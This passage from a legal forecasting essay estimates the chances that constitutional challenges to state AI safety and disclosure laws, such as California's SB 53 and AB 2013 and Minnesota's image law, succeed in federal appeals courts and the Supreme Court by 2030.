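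*Moody* is the main reason to doubt that the justices would then choose a test. If they did, *NIFLA* suggests that a majority would be wary of applying *Zauderer* review to anything resembling an opinion. The Court in *NIFLA* also left health and safety warnings intact, which helps the states. But even the intermediate *Central Hudson* test would count as stricter than *Zauderer* review, so the forecast could come true without strict scrutiny.

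Lawyers mostly argue about what the justices think of compelled speech, but changing that estimate can raise the forecast much less than changing the chance that the justices hear the case. Suppose the Second and Ninth Circuits disagreed and the Justice Department urged the Court to step in, so that the chance of review rose from 20% to 50%. The result would rise to about 7%. If the chance of review stayed at 20%, but near certainty that the justices dislike compelled disclosure raised the last input from 70% to 95%, the result would reach only 4%.

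Changing all five inputs at once gives a rough range. Pessimistic inputs for the developers (50%, 35%, 10%, 50% and 55%) produce 0.5%, and optimistic ones (85%, 65%, 35%, 70% and 80%) produce 11%. The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so 1% to 8% seems a reasonable range.

Long chains of probabilities like this one tend to give estimates that are too low, because people forget to raise the later probabilities to reflect what the earlier events would reveal. For example, if a developer had sued and an appeals court had struck down part of SB 53, the Supreme Court would be much more likely than usual to take the state's petition. The 20% figure is meant to allow for that. People also overlook other ways the same outcome could happen, which would be a serious omission here.

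### How another case could set the rule first

The Supreme Court could change the test for AI safety reports without hearing a case about AI. It has an estimated 35% chance of hearing PhRMA's case by 2030, a 35% chance of hearing one of the social media warning label suits, and a 25% chance of hearing another dispute over compelled disclosure, such as climate reporting. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.65 × 0.65 × 0.75), or 68%. If the Court then chose a general test 65% of the time, and that test were stricter than Zauderer review in 65% of those rulings, the overall chance of a stricter general test would be 29%.

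The cases are not independent. Justices who had just decided a drug price case would have less reason to take a warning label case, though they might also become interested in the whole subject. A fair estimate is about 25%, roughly eight times the chance of a ruling on a frontier safety law itself.

States could also gain from this route. The same figures imply about a one in seven chance that the Court endorses the lenient test for disclosures of this kind. Such a ruling would probably discourage challenges to the more factual duties in the AI laws, though a developer could still argue that a summary of catastrophic risk is an opinion.

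So an AI developer that wants a stricter test may do better to file briefs in other companies' cases, as xAI did in PhRMA's, than to bring its own. Filing a brief costs much less, and the company avoids publicly attacking a disaster prevention law. But the developer could not choose the facts of the case, and a drug company that lost badly could leave the AI industry worse off.

### Forecasts for each kind of claim

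For each claim, the next table estimates the chance that a federal appeals court will rule by the date shown and the chance that the challenger will win if it does. Multiplying the two gives the chance of a win by that date. The rows follow the order in which appeals courts will probably reach the claims. A challenger "wins" if the court blocks the rule or finds it probably invalid, even in part.

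| Claim | Likely first target | Judge by end of | Appeals court rules | Challenger wins, if so | Event that would most change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of training data | California's AB 2013 | 2027 | 85–95% | 15–30% | The Supreme Court takes PhRMA's case |
| Model outputs | Minnesota's image law | 2028 | 55–75% | 50–70% | Minnesota adds exceptions and a fault requirement |
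| Disclosure of safety risks | Risk summaries in SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act | 2029 | 25–45% | 40–60% | The Ninth Circuit's reasoning on AB 2013 |
| Interstate commerce | A state rule on how developers train models | 2029 | 20–35% | 10–20% | Two states impose contradictory rules |
| Agency power | The FTC's policy on AI accuracy, if it is used against a state law | 2029 | 15–30% | 65–80% | The FTC issues a formal regulation |
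| Preemption by a new federal law | SB 53 or a similar state law | 2030 | 10–25% | 55–75% | Congress chooses a floor instead of a ceiling |
| Inspection | Illinois's audits, which start in 2028 | 2030 | 10–25% | 10–20% | A law lets officials enter or copy files without prior review |
| Model weights | A future limit on publishing weights | 2030 | 5–15% | 25–45% | The Supreme Court takes the 3D-printed gun case |

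Disclosure comes first only because the Ninth Circuit has already heard the AB 2013 appeal. The two disclosure rows differ so much because AB 2013 mostly requires facts about a product, while a risk summary requires a judgement. The 35% chance of an appeals court ruling in the safety risks row comes from the worked example.

The outputs claim has the best odds of any that developers are now making. Minnesota's law is very broad and imposes strict liability. The Justice Department also filed in support of xAI in August, as Constantin reports, so the Supreme Court would already know the government's position if the case got that far. But a win would probably rest on the law's breadth. A court could rule that way without deciding whether a chatbot's answers are the developer's own speech, and Minnesota could pass a narrower law the following year.

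In the row on agency power, the likely challengers are states rather than developers. A state that won a case against the FTC would protect its AI laws from the agency, but developers could later cite the precedent against a regulator that wanted to license models under an old statute.

Preemption is the hardest row to estimate because it depends on Congress. If Congress passed the Obernolte–Trahan draft, the suits against the state duties would mostly lose their purpose, and developers who objected to the federal duties would have to file new suits. The administration's aims may be shifting too. In November the Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). An administration that polices AI itself might accept real federal duties in exchange for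 displacing state ones, but this is a guess based on one announcement.

The estimate for claims about publishing model weights is low because there is no law to challenge. If a state banned the publication of powerful models, the chance of an appeals court ruling by 2030 would rise to well over half. The chance of winning would depend on how much harmless publishing the ban covered.

Readers can later check these estimates with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25, so these forecasts should at least beat that. Eight rows are too few to tell skill from luck, especially since some depend on the same votes in Congress and the same nine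 justices.

### Laws and models that change before the appeal ends

A suit filed in January 2027 that took the median 3.4 years would reach a Supreme Court decision in about June 2030. A suit decided in December 2026 after the same amount of time would have been filed in the summer of 2023, before any of the three states had a frontier safety law.

Statutes can change much faster than that. Colorado replaced its first AI law 35 days after xAI sued. Two months later, in July, the FTC's proposal still singled out the repealed law, as *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out. New targets are also appearing. The Associated Press reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president warned them not to. A forecast tied to one statute can therefore fail even if the forecaster understood the law perfectly. The table's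 estimates name likely targets, but a similar law in another state should also count.

The models will also change after the trial record is set. If a judge ruled on an injunction in 2027, the justices could be reading about 2027 models in 2030. By then people might mostly use AI agents, which would weaken any argument based on users' right to listen.

Events could also strengthen or weaken the state's case. A disaster that an AI model helped to cause would make the state's interest look far more concrete than laboratory tests can. A compelled opinion would still be an opinion rather than a fact, but judges would probably be more willing to find that the law passed whatever test they chose. A few years without a serious incident, in which nobody learned anything useful from safety reports, would help the developers by making the state's interest look weaker.

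Early orders may therefore matter more to a company than the final ruling. The Eighth Circuit suspended Minnesota's image law 28 days after the trial judge refused an injunction, and xAI can offer its product there in the meantime. A Supreme Court decision years later might concern a feature that xAI no longer sells.

Legal tests outlast the products that prompted them. *Zauderer* was about a lawyer's advertisement, and four decades later judges are deciding whether its test covers required disclosures about AI training data. If the Supreme Court chooses a test in an AI case, legislatures will have to write their next disclosure laws to satisfy that test, though the statute and the model in dispute may be obsolete by then.
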